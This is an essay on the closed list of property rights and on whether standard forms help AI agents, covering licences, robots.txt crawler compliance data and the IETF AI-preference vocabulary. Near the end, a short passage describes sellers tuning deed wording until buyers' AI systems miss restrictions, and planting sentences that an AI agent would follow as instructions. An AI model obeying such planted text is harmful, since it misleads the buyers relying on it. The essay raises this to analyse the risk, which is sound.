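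Spain and Scotland formally have an open list of property rights, but Chang and Smith, relying on the comparative lawyer Bram Akkermans, report that neither has recognised a new property right since 1840. If a closed list were the only thing preventing new property rights, we would expect many to have appeared in these countries.

South African courts have been more active. A new right in land takes effect there only on registration, and the courts decide which rights qualify. The parties must intend to bind later owners as well as themselves, and the right must take something away from ownership of the land. In a well-known 1926 case, a couple's will required their children to divide a farm by drawing lots, and required whoever drew the part with the homestead to pay the others £200. The court thought the rule about lots could be registered because it limited each child's rights as a co-owner.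 The duty to pay was only personal, but the court allowed its registration too because it was so closely tied to the division.

Even so, Chang and Smith report no great increase in the number of forms in South Africa. When a court and a registrar screen new rights, an open list seems to produce results close to those of a closed list with occasional exceptions. A country thinking of relaxing its rules may therefore have less reason to fear that many unusual new rights will appear. The formal principle also seems to matter less than the attitude of the officials who apply it.

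### Does the rule exist?

Schroeder and Carlson go much further and call the closed list "a rule that doesn't exist", a point they argue in a separate paper, *The Strange Career of Numerus Clausus*. But the lack of court decisions on time-shares in watches is weak evidence about land. In *Keppell*, *Hill* and *Johnson*, the judges gave the novelty of the right as a reason for refusing it, and the Japanese code states the rule outright.

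The common law's rules on particular rights have a combined effect that is hard to distinguish from a closed list, because almost any attempt to create an unusual right in land conflicts with one of them. Leases need a definite term, easements must benefit neighbouring land, and the law of inheritance decides who counts as an heir. Each common-law case arguably rests on a narrow rule of this kind, and judges could apply all these rules without believing in a general principle.

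The sceptics are right that the list is less closed than its name suggests. *Tulk* added a form, the French court added another, and American reformers have loosened the rules on what servitudes may contain. Chang and Smith describe most real systems as having a presumption against new forms but some way to admit a few. Their description fits the decisions better than a complete ban or no rule at all.

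Pomeroy (2014), in *The Shape of Property*, accepts that the forms are few and fixed but doubts that judges kept them that way to reduce information costs. He argues that if judges cared about those costs, they would have standardised the rest of property law too. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, each with its own system and customs for recording deeds, and the rules on what a creditor can take from a debtor vary from state to state. Contract law, which supposedly needs less standardisation, is more uniform. Pomeroy attributes the fixed forms to old English statutes that limited how people could transfer land, so that the Crown would not lose the revenue it collected on transfers.

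This account plausibly explains how the list began, which Chang and Smith say their own theory isn't meant to do. The account is less helpful in explaining why the list lasted, since the Massachusetts judges in *Johnson v Whiton* had no royal revenue to protect. Variation between counties also doesn't prove that judges ignored information costs. A county's recording rules mostly burden people who deal in several counties, and a judge in one state cannot change the law of another. France had a different motive. Merrill and Smith closely associate its closed list with efforts after the Revolution to abolish the many overlapping rights of feudal landholding. Countries seem to have arrived at similar lists for different reasons, which is consistent with the lists being useful but does not establish what they are useful for.

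Reported cases are also a poor sample of what people would like to do with their property. If a lawyer tells a client that a right is impossible, the client will probably choose a lease or a company instead, and no court will hear about it. The disputes that reach court often involve people who drafted their own documents, such as the landlord who wrote "furnished for duration" in a rent book. We therefore can't use reported cases to estimate how many useful arrangements the closed list has prevented.

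A lack of new rights or court cases can have several explanations. The lack of new rights in Spain since 1840 might mean that the existing forms meet people's needs, or that lawyers expect judges to refuse anything else. The absence of cases about watches might mean that nobody doubts the rule, or that hardly anyone wants to share a watch. People do sometimes test the rule. Chang and Smith mention Taiwanese property developers who try, through their contracts with landowners, to bind the owners' spouses, children and parents, none of whom has signed.

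Even a full judicial opinion may mislead. Chang and Smith describe recent research on *Garner v. Gerrish* which concludes that the court badly misunderstood the relationship between the two men and probably let the tenant profit from abusing the landlord's trust. Judges usually explain why a right fits or fails to fit a form, but they almost never record how much work the right would have caused other buyers, which is the quantity the information-cost theory depends on.

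### New things and new rights

The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removed a doubt about whether things such as crypto-tokens can be property, but added no new form of property right. It leaves courts to decide which things qualify as property. The holder of a token can own it outright or hold it on trust for someone else, as with other personal property.

The Act also leaves open what an owner can do when someone interferes with a digital asset. The main remedy for goods is the tort of conversion, which makes a person liable for treating someone else's property as their own, for example by taking or selling it. The House of Lords held in 2007 that conversion in English law applies only to physical things. American courts are divided. New York's highest court allowed a claim for electronic data in 2007, and a Missouri court allowed one for a domain name in 2020. But a California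 court held in 2022 that copying someone's files without permission was not a property tort.

Newman and Smith (2024), in *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement*, propose a limited extension of conversion to intangibles. Conversion developed around possession, so it fits the theft of a bag better than the copying of a file, which leaves the owner with the file. Courts could often avoid this difficulty when shares and bonds were paper certificates, because stealing the paper amounted to stealing the asset, but most of those certificates have disappeared.

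Newman and Smith would apply conversion to some intangible things when a defendant denies the owner *all* access to them. In the New York case, for example, an insurance company ended its agreement with an agent and took back the computers it had leased to him, which also held his personal and customer data. He lost all access to the data, so his loss resembled losing a filing cabinet. Newman and Smith would not treat it as conversion if the company had copied the files and left him with his own copies.

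Newman and Smith reject the simpler solution of redefining possession to include exclusive control of a file. Every unauthorised copy would then violate a property right, even if copyright law deliberately allowed it. Copyright has limits and exceptions for good reasons, and the wider definition would let owners get round them. Newman and Smith call this "back-door intellectual property".

Their limit also protects the closed list. Suppose a supplier owes a shop monthly deliveries under a detailed contract. The shop has a valuable claim that it can often sell, but only the supplier has to perform. If conversion applied fully to such claims, everyone else might have to respect them too, and that duty could depend on terms they had never read. Newman and Smith warn that the full content of private contracts could then bind the public. Each contract could in effect create its own property right,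 which would be a much larger change than recognising a new kind of thing.

By contrast, a duty not to lock people out of their data is almost as simple as a duty not to take their bags. What strangers must do does not depend on the terms between the owner and anybody else. The proposal therefore extends an existing remedy to more things without adding a new form of right.

But the word "all" will cause some difficulty. An intruder who deletes the only copy of a photograph has clearly denied the owner all access to it. If the owner has a backup, the same act would apparently fall outside the rule, even though the intruder may not have known whether one existed. Someone who encrypts a company's files for a weekend and then restores them is even harder to classify. A court could ask how long the owner was locked out, as it might with a borrowed car, but that would make the rule slightly harder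 for a stranger to apply.

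## Field evidence from digital licences and web crawler signals

Copyright owners can tailor rights in ways that the closed list doesn't allow for landowners. A company that sells a million copies of an ebook can write its own terms of use, attach them to every copy and write different terms for the next book. The market for digital goods is therefore close to the one Merrill and Smith warned about, in which owners create whatever rights they like.

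Mulligan (2012), in *A Numerus Clausus Principle for Intellectual Property*, argues that copyrights and patents need a closed list of standard forms even more than land does. A buyer can walk round a field but can't see the limits of a copyright, and finding out who has bought or licensed parts of it can be expensive or impossible. Custom terms add to what the buyer must check.

The number is only partly open, however. Mezzanotte, in *The Interrelation Between Intellectual Property Licenses and the Doctrine of Numerus Clausus*, points out that legislatures control the basic rights, such as copyrights, patents and trade marks. Nobody can create a new one by contract, but a copyright owner can divide the right into almost any combination of licences.

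The law blog Written Description summarises several of Mulligan's examples. One television series came out on DVD with a new soundtrack because the original songs were not licensed again. The copyright in the Betty Boop cartoons became separated from the copyright in the character, which caused confusion about who owned what. The Betty Boop example supports Mulligan better, because the DVD's producers may have known whose permission they needed and failed to get it, which is a problem of too many vetoes.

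Custom terms also serve useful purposes. Suppose 100 firms would each pay $200 for a program and 400 students would each pay $30. If the seller has to choose one price, $200 is best, bringing in $20,000 but leaving the students without the program. If the seller can also offer students a $30 licence that they may not pass on, it earns $32,000 and everyone gets the program. A rule that made every copy resaleable would let firms buy the students' copies, so the seller would probably stop offering the $30 licence.

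Because people are free to write their own licences, they have also created arrangements that no legislature had thought of. In the 1980s, the programmer Richard Stallman wrote the GNU General Public License, or GPL, which lets anyone copy and change a program as long as they pass on the same freedom with any version they distribute. Under a strict closed list of licence types, Stallman would first have had to persuade Congress to add this one.

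Mulligan accepts that standardisation can frustrate people's intentions and prevent useful differences in price, and would require it only where the benefits exceed these drawbacks. The case for requiring it is weaker for patents, because the parties usually know what they are doing, patents expire fairly soon, and a central register of licences might clear up most of the confusion. It is stronger for ordinary consumers, who rarely read the terms. Mulligan suggests letting people resell or give away a digital work, provided only one device uses it at a time.

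### What buyers think they have bought

Perzanowski and Hoofnagle (2017), in *What We Buy When We "Buy Now"*, tested how well consumers understand these terms. They built a fictional online shop and showed it to 1,299 American internet users, whose age, sex and income matched the national population. Each person chose a book, album or film and then saw one of four product pages. Three pages offered a digital copy, one with a "Buy Now" button, one with a "License Now" button and one with a short list of what the buyer could and could not do. The fourth offered a paperback, CD or Blu-ray disc with a "Buy Now" button.

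The digital pages linked to terms of use based on Amazon's. Of the 970 people who saw these pages, 14 (1.4%) opened the terms. The low rate is unsurprising, given that Apple's terms for iTunes ran to over 19,000 words.

Among people who saw "Buy Now" on a digital copy, 83% thought they would own it and 86% thought they could keep it for as long as they liked. More than 40% thought they could lend it or give it away, nearly 30% thought they could leave it in a will, and 16% thought they could resell it, although the terms allowed none of these transfers.

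People who saw "License Now" instead of "Buy Now" were less likely to think they owned the copy. For ebooks, the share who thought so fell from 86% to 50%. But the wording didn't help them work out their actual rights. On a seven-point test of those rights, they scored 2.27 on average, compared with 2.45 for people who saw "Buy Now", a difference that was not statistically significant. A licence can contain almost any terms, so buyers could learn very little from the word.

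The short list of rights worked better and raised the average score to 3.0. It reduced the share of ebook shoppers who expected to be able to resell from 12% to 6%, but did not change the share for films. Sellers could provide such a list without a change in the law, so the result gives some support to Hansmann and Kraakman's emphasis on notice. Respondents saw the list only once, probably for a few seconds, and might learn more from seeing it often.

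People who saw the physical goods scored 4.7. Familiarity with ordinary ownership, a standard form people know from childhood, could explain this score, but so could a habit of answering "yes". The right answer to most of the questions was "yes" for physical goods and "no" for digital ones, so someone who answered "yes" to everything would have done well on a paperback and badly on an ebook. Even for physical goods, 36% wrongly thought they could not resell what they had bought. The survey is good evidence that people skip custom terms and assume that familiar rules apply, but weaker evidence that they understand those rules.

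### Licences that do not combine

Programmers read licences more carefully than people who buy songs, but they have had too many to compare. Companies and foundations kept writing new open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share a program on stated conditions. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that decides which licences meet its definition of open source, has approved more than a hundred. In 2006 one of its committees grouped the licences approved by then to show developers which were popular and which were redundant.

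A long list of licences is especially troublesome for software because programs contain parts from many sources. Someone who combines two parts has to satisfy both licences, so a hundred licences produce 4,950 possible pairs to check.

The conflict between version 2 of the GPL and version 2.0 of the Apache License is an example. Both let people use and share code for free. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must license the whole program under the GPL and may not add further restrictions. Under the Apache License, anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent loses their own patent licence for it. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers this a further restriction, so in its view a developer can combine the two for private use but can't lawfully distribute the result if the GPL code is available only under version 2.

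Neither licence is especially hard to understand, but combining them causes trouble. This shows that standard forms need to fit together, as Merrill and Smith's building blocks do, as well as have clear meanings. The Foundation made the combination possible in 2007 by writing version 3 of the GPL to accept code under the Apache License.

Creative Commons, an American non-profit, tried to avoid such a tangle by starting with a short list. It published its first licences in 2002 for writing, pictures, music and other creative works. All six current licences require users to credit the author. The author decides whether to allow commercial use, and whether to allow adaptations, forbid them, or allow them only under the same licence, which makes six combinations.

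Each of the six Creative Commons licences comes in three versions. Lawyers and courts use the full legal text. Most people read a one-page summary in plain language. Software reads a standard link or code attached to the work, so a search engine can, for example, find only photographs licensed for commercial use. An author can pick a licence in a minute, and a user who has learned the six can recognise them on millions of works.

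Creative Commons partly answers Merrill and Smith's doubts that private bodies can supply standards for cheap and scattered goods. Its task was easier than a watch certifier's, because a label costs almost nothing to copy and the courts already enforced copyright. It also shows that people may adopt a short list of licences without compulsion. But authors remain free to write other licences, so the six Creative Commons licences reduce the effort of reading terms only for works that use them.

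Even with the list, nobody can adapt two works into one if the first requires the ordinary share-alike licence and the second requires the non-commercial version, because the result would have to carry both. The term "non-commercial" is also hard to apply, although it is easy to recognise. A charity that puts a photograph on a page asking for donations may reasonably be unsure whether that use is commercial.

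### Labels on training data

AI developers depend on licence labels when they choose data to train their models. They often take datasets from hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where uploaders can state a dataset's licence in a standard field. Software can read this field instantly but can't verify that the uploader filled it in correctly.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. They compared the licence terms set by the original creators with the labels on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and the error rate was above 50%. The wrong labels were often more permissive than the creators' terms.

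The way people build datasets makes such mistakes easy. One group compiles exam questions and limits them to research use, a second adds them to a larger collection, and a third uploads that collection with a single label. The original condition can be lost at either of the later steps, so a developer whose software reads every label correctly would still break many creators' terms.

A shorter list of licences might make labels easier to read, but it wouldn't correct false ones. The audit supports Hansmann and Kraakman's point that a label must be reliable as well as easy to understand. A register of each dataset's sources might help more than simpler licences.

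### How robots.txt works

Most web pages carry no licence label. Site owners usually signal to crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, with a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the website. They have used such files since 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, standardised the format in 2022.

The file contains groups of rules. Each group names a crawler, or uses an asterisk for all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site that it should or should not fetch. When two rules in a group conflict, the one that matches more of the address applies. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch everything, but if a server error keeps the crawler from reading the file, it should fetch nothing.

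A site owner can get even these simple rules wrong. Suppose an owner tells all crawlers to stay out of a folder called "private" and adds a separate group of rules telling GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay out of "drafts". The owner probably wants GPTBot to avoid both folders. But a crawler that finds a group with its own name ignores the general group, so the rules allow GPTBot to fetch everything in "private".

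A robots.txt file does not create a property right. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's statement that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The site's owner may own the server and hold the copyright in the pages, but the file is only a request about how crawlers use them. European Union law is a partial exception, since it lets copyright owners use machine-readable signals to opt out of much text and data mining.

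Compliance with robots.txt therefore can't show whether crawlers respect property or whether the law should refuse to enforce unusual rights. But it can help show how much standard terms help, which is a narrower part of the information-cost theory, because millions of site owners are writing instructions for strangers who will never ask them a question.

#### What the file leaves out

A site uses robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch, but it can't use the file to allow fetching for one purpose and forbid it for another. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, adds that a site can't use robots.txt to state a price or a licence, or to check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot.

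AI companies have partly made up for this by giving their crawlers different names for different jobs. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user asks. A site can block GPTBot and allow the other two, but its owner has to know every company's crawler names and keep up with new ones.

Few small companies seem to give AI crawlers specific instructions. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups on 7 October 2026 and found that 467 (82%) did not name any AI crawler. Eighteen sites blocked at least one training crawler, and three blocked an AI search crawler. Only fifteen blocked a training crawler while allowing all the AI search crawlers.

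Start-ups want people to find them, so many are probably happy for AI companies to read their pages. Others may never have thought about it, and a crawler cannot distinguish between the two groups. Owners of more valuable text have done more to restrict crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023, but a year later they covered over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in the training collections researchers examined.

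### Agreeing on what "training" means

The IETF set up a working group to write a standard vocabulary for these preferences, so that a site could give one instruction to every AI company. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records that the group moved a deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. Slides from an IETF meeting in October 2025 report that an attempt to finalise the vocabulary had failed because members disagreed more than the chairs had realised. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms.

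The August 2026 draft contained just two categories, AI training and search. A site writes "train-ai=n" to refuse training or "search=y" to allow search. Even these proved hard to define, although the label for training stayed the same:

- In December 2025, Keller and Thomson (2025), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, applied it to the training of foundation models, meaning large models with many uses.
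- In April 2026, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, the group preferred a broader definition that covered the production or refinement of any AI model.
- By August 2026, Keller and Thomson had limited it to models "used to generate synthetic content".

A company would have been free to train a small spam filter on a site's pages under the first definition. Doing so would have gone against the site's wishes under the second, but would be allowed again under the third. Some members pointed out in April that the narrower definitions also leave a gap, because a company could train a model for some other purpose and later use it to generate text.

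Members had similar arguments about search. They wanted to let search engines show links and short extracts but not write summaries that replace the page. They then had to decide how to treat translations and text read aloud for blind users. In a poll at the April meeting, 75% voted to drop the requirement that extracts be word for word.

The draft works like a closed list. A program that reads the preferences must ignore any label it doesn't recognise, and only a new published standard can add a category. If a site owner invents a label to forbid the use of pages in poetry, a program following the draft will ignore it, much as the Massachusetts court disregarded the grandfather's new kind of inheritance. No judge or property statute forced the engineers to make this choice, which suggests that the reading problem is real. They also accepted that strict forms can defeat an owner's intentions,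 as in property law. A site owner who writes "Train-AI=n", with capital letters, has expressed no preference, because the format is case-sensitive.

The standard is still unfinished. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for website owners, reports that the vocabulary was under discussion at the end of October and that the latest draft distinguishes a third use, feeding pages into an AI system's answers.

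At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a shared signal for refusing AI training, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes writing the signal as an ordinary robots.txt group that names a purpose instead of a crawler. Existing software can read the format, and a site no longer has to name every company's training crawler. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's participation as voluntary and promises to implement the signal "in the coming months".

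The companies agree more on the label than on what it covers. Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, notes that they are handling it differently. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Google will also apply it to grounding, so its Gemini models will not consult a labelled page to support an answer. A site owner who objects to training but is happy for the site to appear in Gemini's answers may therefore block more than intended. In the terms of German property law, the companies have *Typenzwang*, a limited number of forms, but still lack *Typenfixierung*, a fixed content for each form.

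Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its first full version appeared in December 2025. A line in robots.txt points to a separate file with the site's licence terms, which can include a price for each page crawled or each use in an answer. Licence terms can therefore vary much more, but a crawler has more to process before it knows whether it may proceed. RSL limits the extra work by giving common uses and payment methods standard names. According to the April minutes, both RSL and Cloudflare's Content-Signal, a rival addition to robots.txt, have a category for AI input that is meant to be compatible with the IETF's vocabulary. Few start-ups use such additions so far. Mehri and colleagues found a Content-Signal line on 26 of their 569 sites.

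### Unread, misread and ignored

A standard signal helps only if crawlers read it and act on it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested this on a busy website at their university. They used four versions of its robots.txt file for two weeks each. In the first, they left nearly everything open. In the second, they asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages. In the third, they restricted most crawlers to one folder, and in the fourth, they asked most to stay out completely. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, including those of Google and Bing.

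The table shows the percentage of requests from some well-known AI crawlers that complied.

| Crawler | Company promises to obey | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63 | 31 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91 | 13 | 100 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84 | 44 | 4 |
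| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93 | 90 | 20 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40 | 0 | 3 |

The figures for waiting overstate how far crawlers followed the instruction. Many already left 30 seconds between pages before they were asked to, and Kim and colleagues counted a crawler that made only one request as compliant. In the final column, 100 means that the crawler fetched only robots.txt.

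Averaged across all kinds of bot, compliance fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the single folder and 26% for the complete ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey strict instructions less often. But OpenAI's two crawlers ignored the folder rule most of the time and followed the complete ban perfectly. This fits Smith's account of exclusion, which suggests that "keep out" is easier to follow than "keep out except here". The order of the tests could also explain it, since a crawler that was slow to detect the third version might have broken it by accident and then caught up by the fourth. Amazon's and Anthropic's crawlers followed both rules, so the folder rule can't have been very hard to follow.

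Clearer wording in robots.txt would not help with bots that never read the file or that follow an old version of it. In the test of the 30-second delay, 9 of 34 bots didn't fetch the file, and in each of the other two tests 15 of 47 didn't. On three other sites with fixed rules, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, so crawlers may still be following the old rules days after a site owner adds a restriction.

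Other crawlers fetch the file and break its rules anyway. The server's log records what they did but not why. A crawler might have applied the wrong group of rules, as in the example of the "private" folder, or its operator might have told it to ignore them. A crawler could easily mishandle a rule with exceptions, but a complete ban is hard to misunderstand, so a crawler that has read one and keeps fetching pages is probably ignoring it. ByteDance made no promise to obey, and its 3% looks much more like the result of a policy than of a reading error.

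Applebot's 4% is harder to explain, since Apple promises to obey robots.txt. Kim and colleagues warn that anybody can send requests under another crawler's name, and they attribute some apparent violations to such impostors. Robots.txt has no rule for verifying who a visitor is, so some requests logged as Applebot's may have come from someone else's crawler.

Companies can also disagree about whether the file applies to them. Site owners originally wrote these rules for programs that follow links from page to page. A program that opens one page at a user's request is more like a web browser, and an agent working inside the user's own account is even less like a crawler. A company that exempts such programs understands the rules but disputes which programs they cover. A better definition could settle this kind of dispute, and the IETF group is trying to write such definitions for training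 and search.

A better definition won't stop an operator who has decided to take the pages anyway. The site can then only refuse the request at the server or in a firewall, which works whether or not the crawler can interpret the reason. Seven of the 600 start-up sites in Mehri and colleagues' original sample refused the researchers' request for robots.txt in this way. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler should treat that refusal as permission to fetch everything.

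## Arguments for and against property as a limit on AI action

People use property to stay out of each other's way without having to ask what everybody wants. An AI agent might use it for the same purpose. The argument for this has three premises:

- An AI agent needs limits that it can apply without knowing everyone's preferences.
- Property supplies such limits, because the exclusion rule tells strangers to leave a thing alone unless its owner consents.
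- Property can do this because strangers can easily tell what it requires of them.

If all this is true, developers have a good reason to train agents to respect property. Lawmakers also have a reason to keep property simple enough for agents to understand, which would give the closed list a new purpose. No writer on AI safety appears to have connected the closed list with AI in this way, so we must assemble the argument from people who defend parts of it or similar arguments.

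### Why not rely on preferences?

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to free up space on a server that it shares with other firms. Deleting files could affect the firm's customers, the other firms and their customers. To satisfy all these people, the agent would have to find out who they are, what each wants and how to weigh their wishes against each other. If it respects property instead, it can delete the firm's own files, leave the rest alone and ask when it can't tell who owns a file.

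Preferences still matter in the second case, because an owner's consent depends on what the owner wants. But the agent needs an answer from only one owner, and it has a default to follow if no answer comes.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives broader reasons for doubting that AI systems should simply follow preferences. People may hold values that can't be compared on a single scale, and the standard theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. Respect for strangers' property would be an obvious candidate, with the practical advantage that most people already know the basic rule.

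Property also protects people from other people's preferences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. The sect is harmless compared with Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A liberal neighbour has no complaint about the sect, however pointless its hobby. Carlsmith calls property a "paradigm example" of the boundaries that let people with different values live together. *The technology of liberalism* similarly describes liberalism as giving each person a sphere, including their body and property, that others may not violate. An agent that respects these boundaries does not need a theory of what is best, as it would if it tried to put every backyard to its best use.

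### Does legal property count as a boundary?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he defines a boundary as an "approximate causal separation of regions" in physical or abstract space. Roughly, this means that what happens on one side has little effect on the other. The examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a computer firewall, a national border and the fence around a family's yard.

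Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that questions about boundaries arise even for someone who wants to combine everybody's preferences into a single score. As an invented example, suppose a scoring method adds up the benefits within each household and then multiplies the household totals. Of four people in two households, two gain 4 points each and two gain nothing. If the two who gain live in separate households, the score is 4 × 4 = 16. If they live together, it is 8 × 0 = 0. Anyone using this method must therefore decide where the boundaries between households lie before calculating the score.

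Legal property is less clearly a boundary in Critch's sense. Critch warns that a boundary is not "just" an "arbitrary constraint or social norm". A fence qualifies because it keeps people out, but the owner of an unfenced field has only a legal right. A physical barrier can also protect someone who has no legal right, as when a thief hides a stolen watch in a drawer. An agent that looked only for causal separation would then respect the thief's claim instead of the owner's.

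The best case for including property is that a rule can create separation when people follow it. Most people stay out of unfenced gardens, so what happens there depends much more on the owner than on passers-by. Critch's example of a national border supports this, because long stretches of many borders are only lines on a map. They separate countries because people and governments act on them. But if property is a boundary only because people respect it, the fact that it is a boundary gives a powerful newcomer little reason to respect it too.

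A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* points out that property boundaries vary widely with local law and custom, but still sees an advantage in using them, because designers could build systems to match boundaries the law already protects. This seems right for agents that work with other people's files and servers today. Their developers can't wait for a theory that derives ownership from physics, and such a theory would probably misjudge who owns a stolen watch.

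The researcher davidad, interviewed in that post, wants to use boundaries as a mathematical test of safety. People would first build a formal model of the world with AI's help. A very capable, isolated AI would then propose plans for limited tasks. People would use a plan only after verifying that it met safety conditions, including one against violating humans' natural boundaries. The AI would not have to care about anybody. Davidad hopes that a fairly short list of conditions could make human extinction very unlikely without anyone having to write down all of ethics.

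These boundaries mainly surround people, with some role for animals and perhaps institutions. A system that protected everyone's skin would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour, even if the patient had agreed. Property law has dealt with this kind of problem for centuries. To solve it, Davidad wants to add "boundary protocols" that would let people consent to a crossing, but doesn't yet know how to work out the mathematics.

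Leases, easements and mortgages are protocols of this kind, since each lets another person cross a boundary for a recognised purpose. They are written in words, not equations, so an agent that reads ordinary language could use them directly, but a proof checker couldn't.

### Giving agents legal duties

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. Earlier writers often assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability.

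Legal duties now fall only on the people and companies behind an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the agent itself a "legal actor", an entity that has duties and whose actions count as its own, whether or not it has rights. They compare it to a knife that could perceive it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. It would seem reasonable to require such a knife to do so. The people who make and use the agent would still be responsible for it.

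A simpler alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, expects this comparison to become strained. Agents may copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing any of this.

Duties to respect property should be easier to apply to AI systems than most other duties, because the basic rules about entering land and taking goods depend mostly on what a person did. If a thousand copies of an agent each take one file, it may be hard to say what the agent intended, but it is still possible to establish that the files belonged to someone who hadn't agreed. Laws against unauthorised access to computers fit this argument less well, because they often depend on what the intruder knew or intended.

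O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that law is a more legitimate limit than values chosen by an AI company. Elected legislatures write much of the law, people widely agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Property has these advantages, but it also has the law's faults. The law once allowed people to own other people, and an agent that had respected every property right would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. Legitimacy therefore depends on a tolerable legal system.

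*Law-Following AI* leaves open which laws an agent should follow and how strictly, and it doesn't single out property. It suggests that an agent in doubt might predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude any chance of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. Standard property forms would make such predictions easier. A court that has decided hundreds of cases about leases will probably treat the next lease in much the same way, but there are no past cases about a right that an owner has just invented.

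### If machines could read everything

Merrill and Smith's own theory is the most direct objection to linking the closed list with AI, since it predicts more property forms when information becomes easier to obtain. AI systems can now process a long legal document in seconds, so the closed list may be losing its purpose just as AI agents become common.

In the watch example, A's Monday right was worth $10 and imposed $1 of checking on each of a hundred owners. For society to break even, AI readers would have to reduce that cost to 10 cents per owner, or $10 in total. At one cent per owner, the total would be $1 and society would be $9 better off.

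But a reader that costs little to use may still make mistakes. Suppose each of the 100 owners faces a 1% chance of a misreading that costs $50. The expected loss is 50 cents per owner, or $50 in all. The Monday right brings a benefit of only $10, so it would leave society $40 worse off even if reading were free.

| Checking cost per owner | Expected cost of misreading per owner | Total cost for 100 owners | Net result of a $10 right |
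|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | – | $100 | $90 loss |
| $0.10 | – | $10 | break even |
| $0.01 | – | $1 | $9 gain |
| $0.00 | $0.50 | $50 | $40 loss |
| $0.00 | $0.10 | $10 | break even |

In general, if *n* owners each pay *c* to check and face a probability *q* of a mistake that costs *L*, a custom right worth *b* is worth allowing only if *b* > *n*(*c* + *qL*). If checking is free and $50 is at stake, the error rate has to be below 0.2%, or one mistake in 500.

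These invented figures may exaggerate the danger. If A's watch is the only one with a Monday right, a reader that misses such rights one time in ten causes a total expected loss of $5 across the market, and the right is still worth having. A 1% chance of a mistake for every owner is realistic only if the reader also gets ordinary watches wrong, for example by mistaking a harmless clause for a restriction and passing up a good purchase. The right would also be easier to justify if several owners wanted one. The result depends heavily on how often AI systems misread property documents, which we can learn only by testing them.

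#### Wording that is meant to deceive

Relying on an average error rate also assumes that nobody is trying to cause errors. A seller who profits from a hidden restriction could test different wordings on the AI system that buyers use until it missed the restriction. A deed might define "Monday" on page 90 to include every weekday, or contain a sentence that a human reader would skip but an AI agent would follow as an instruction. If most buyers relied on the same system, the trick would work on nearly all of them.

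The closed list limits the damage, because a court would refuse to enforce the hidden right against a later buyer whether or not the buyer's software had detected it. Supporters of custom rights could answer that courts should refuse to enforce misleading terms, or that a register should accept only terms in a format that machines read reliably. Either rule would help, but the first would lead to disputes about which terms are misleading, and the second would bring back a lot of standardisation.

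#### People who still have to read

Even if machines can read deeds easily, some people will still need to understand them. An owner needs to know what an agent has bought, a judge needs to understand the right to enforce it, and a neighbour may not use AI at all. If only machines could follow the deeds, people would have trouble noticing when their agents had misread them. An agent could summarise a deed, but a short summary works best when the agent can use a familiar word such as "lease" and then mention a few exceptions.

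Making each document easier to read may not reduce the total effort spent on reading. If reading a document takes a hundredth of the effort but agents lead people to deal with a thousand times as many things, the total effort rises tenfold.

Even so, the objection is serious. If AI systems became accurate and hard to fool, buyers could cope with many more forms than they can now. The case for a short list would then be much weaker, though Dorfman's argument from authority would remain.

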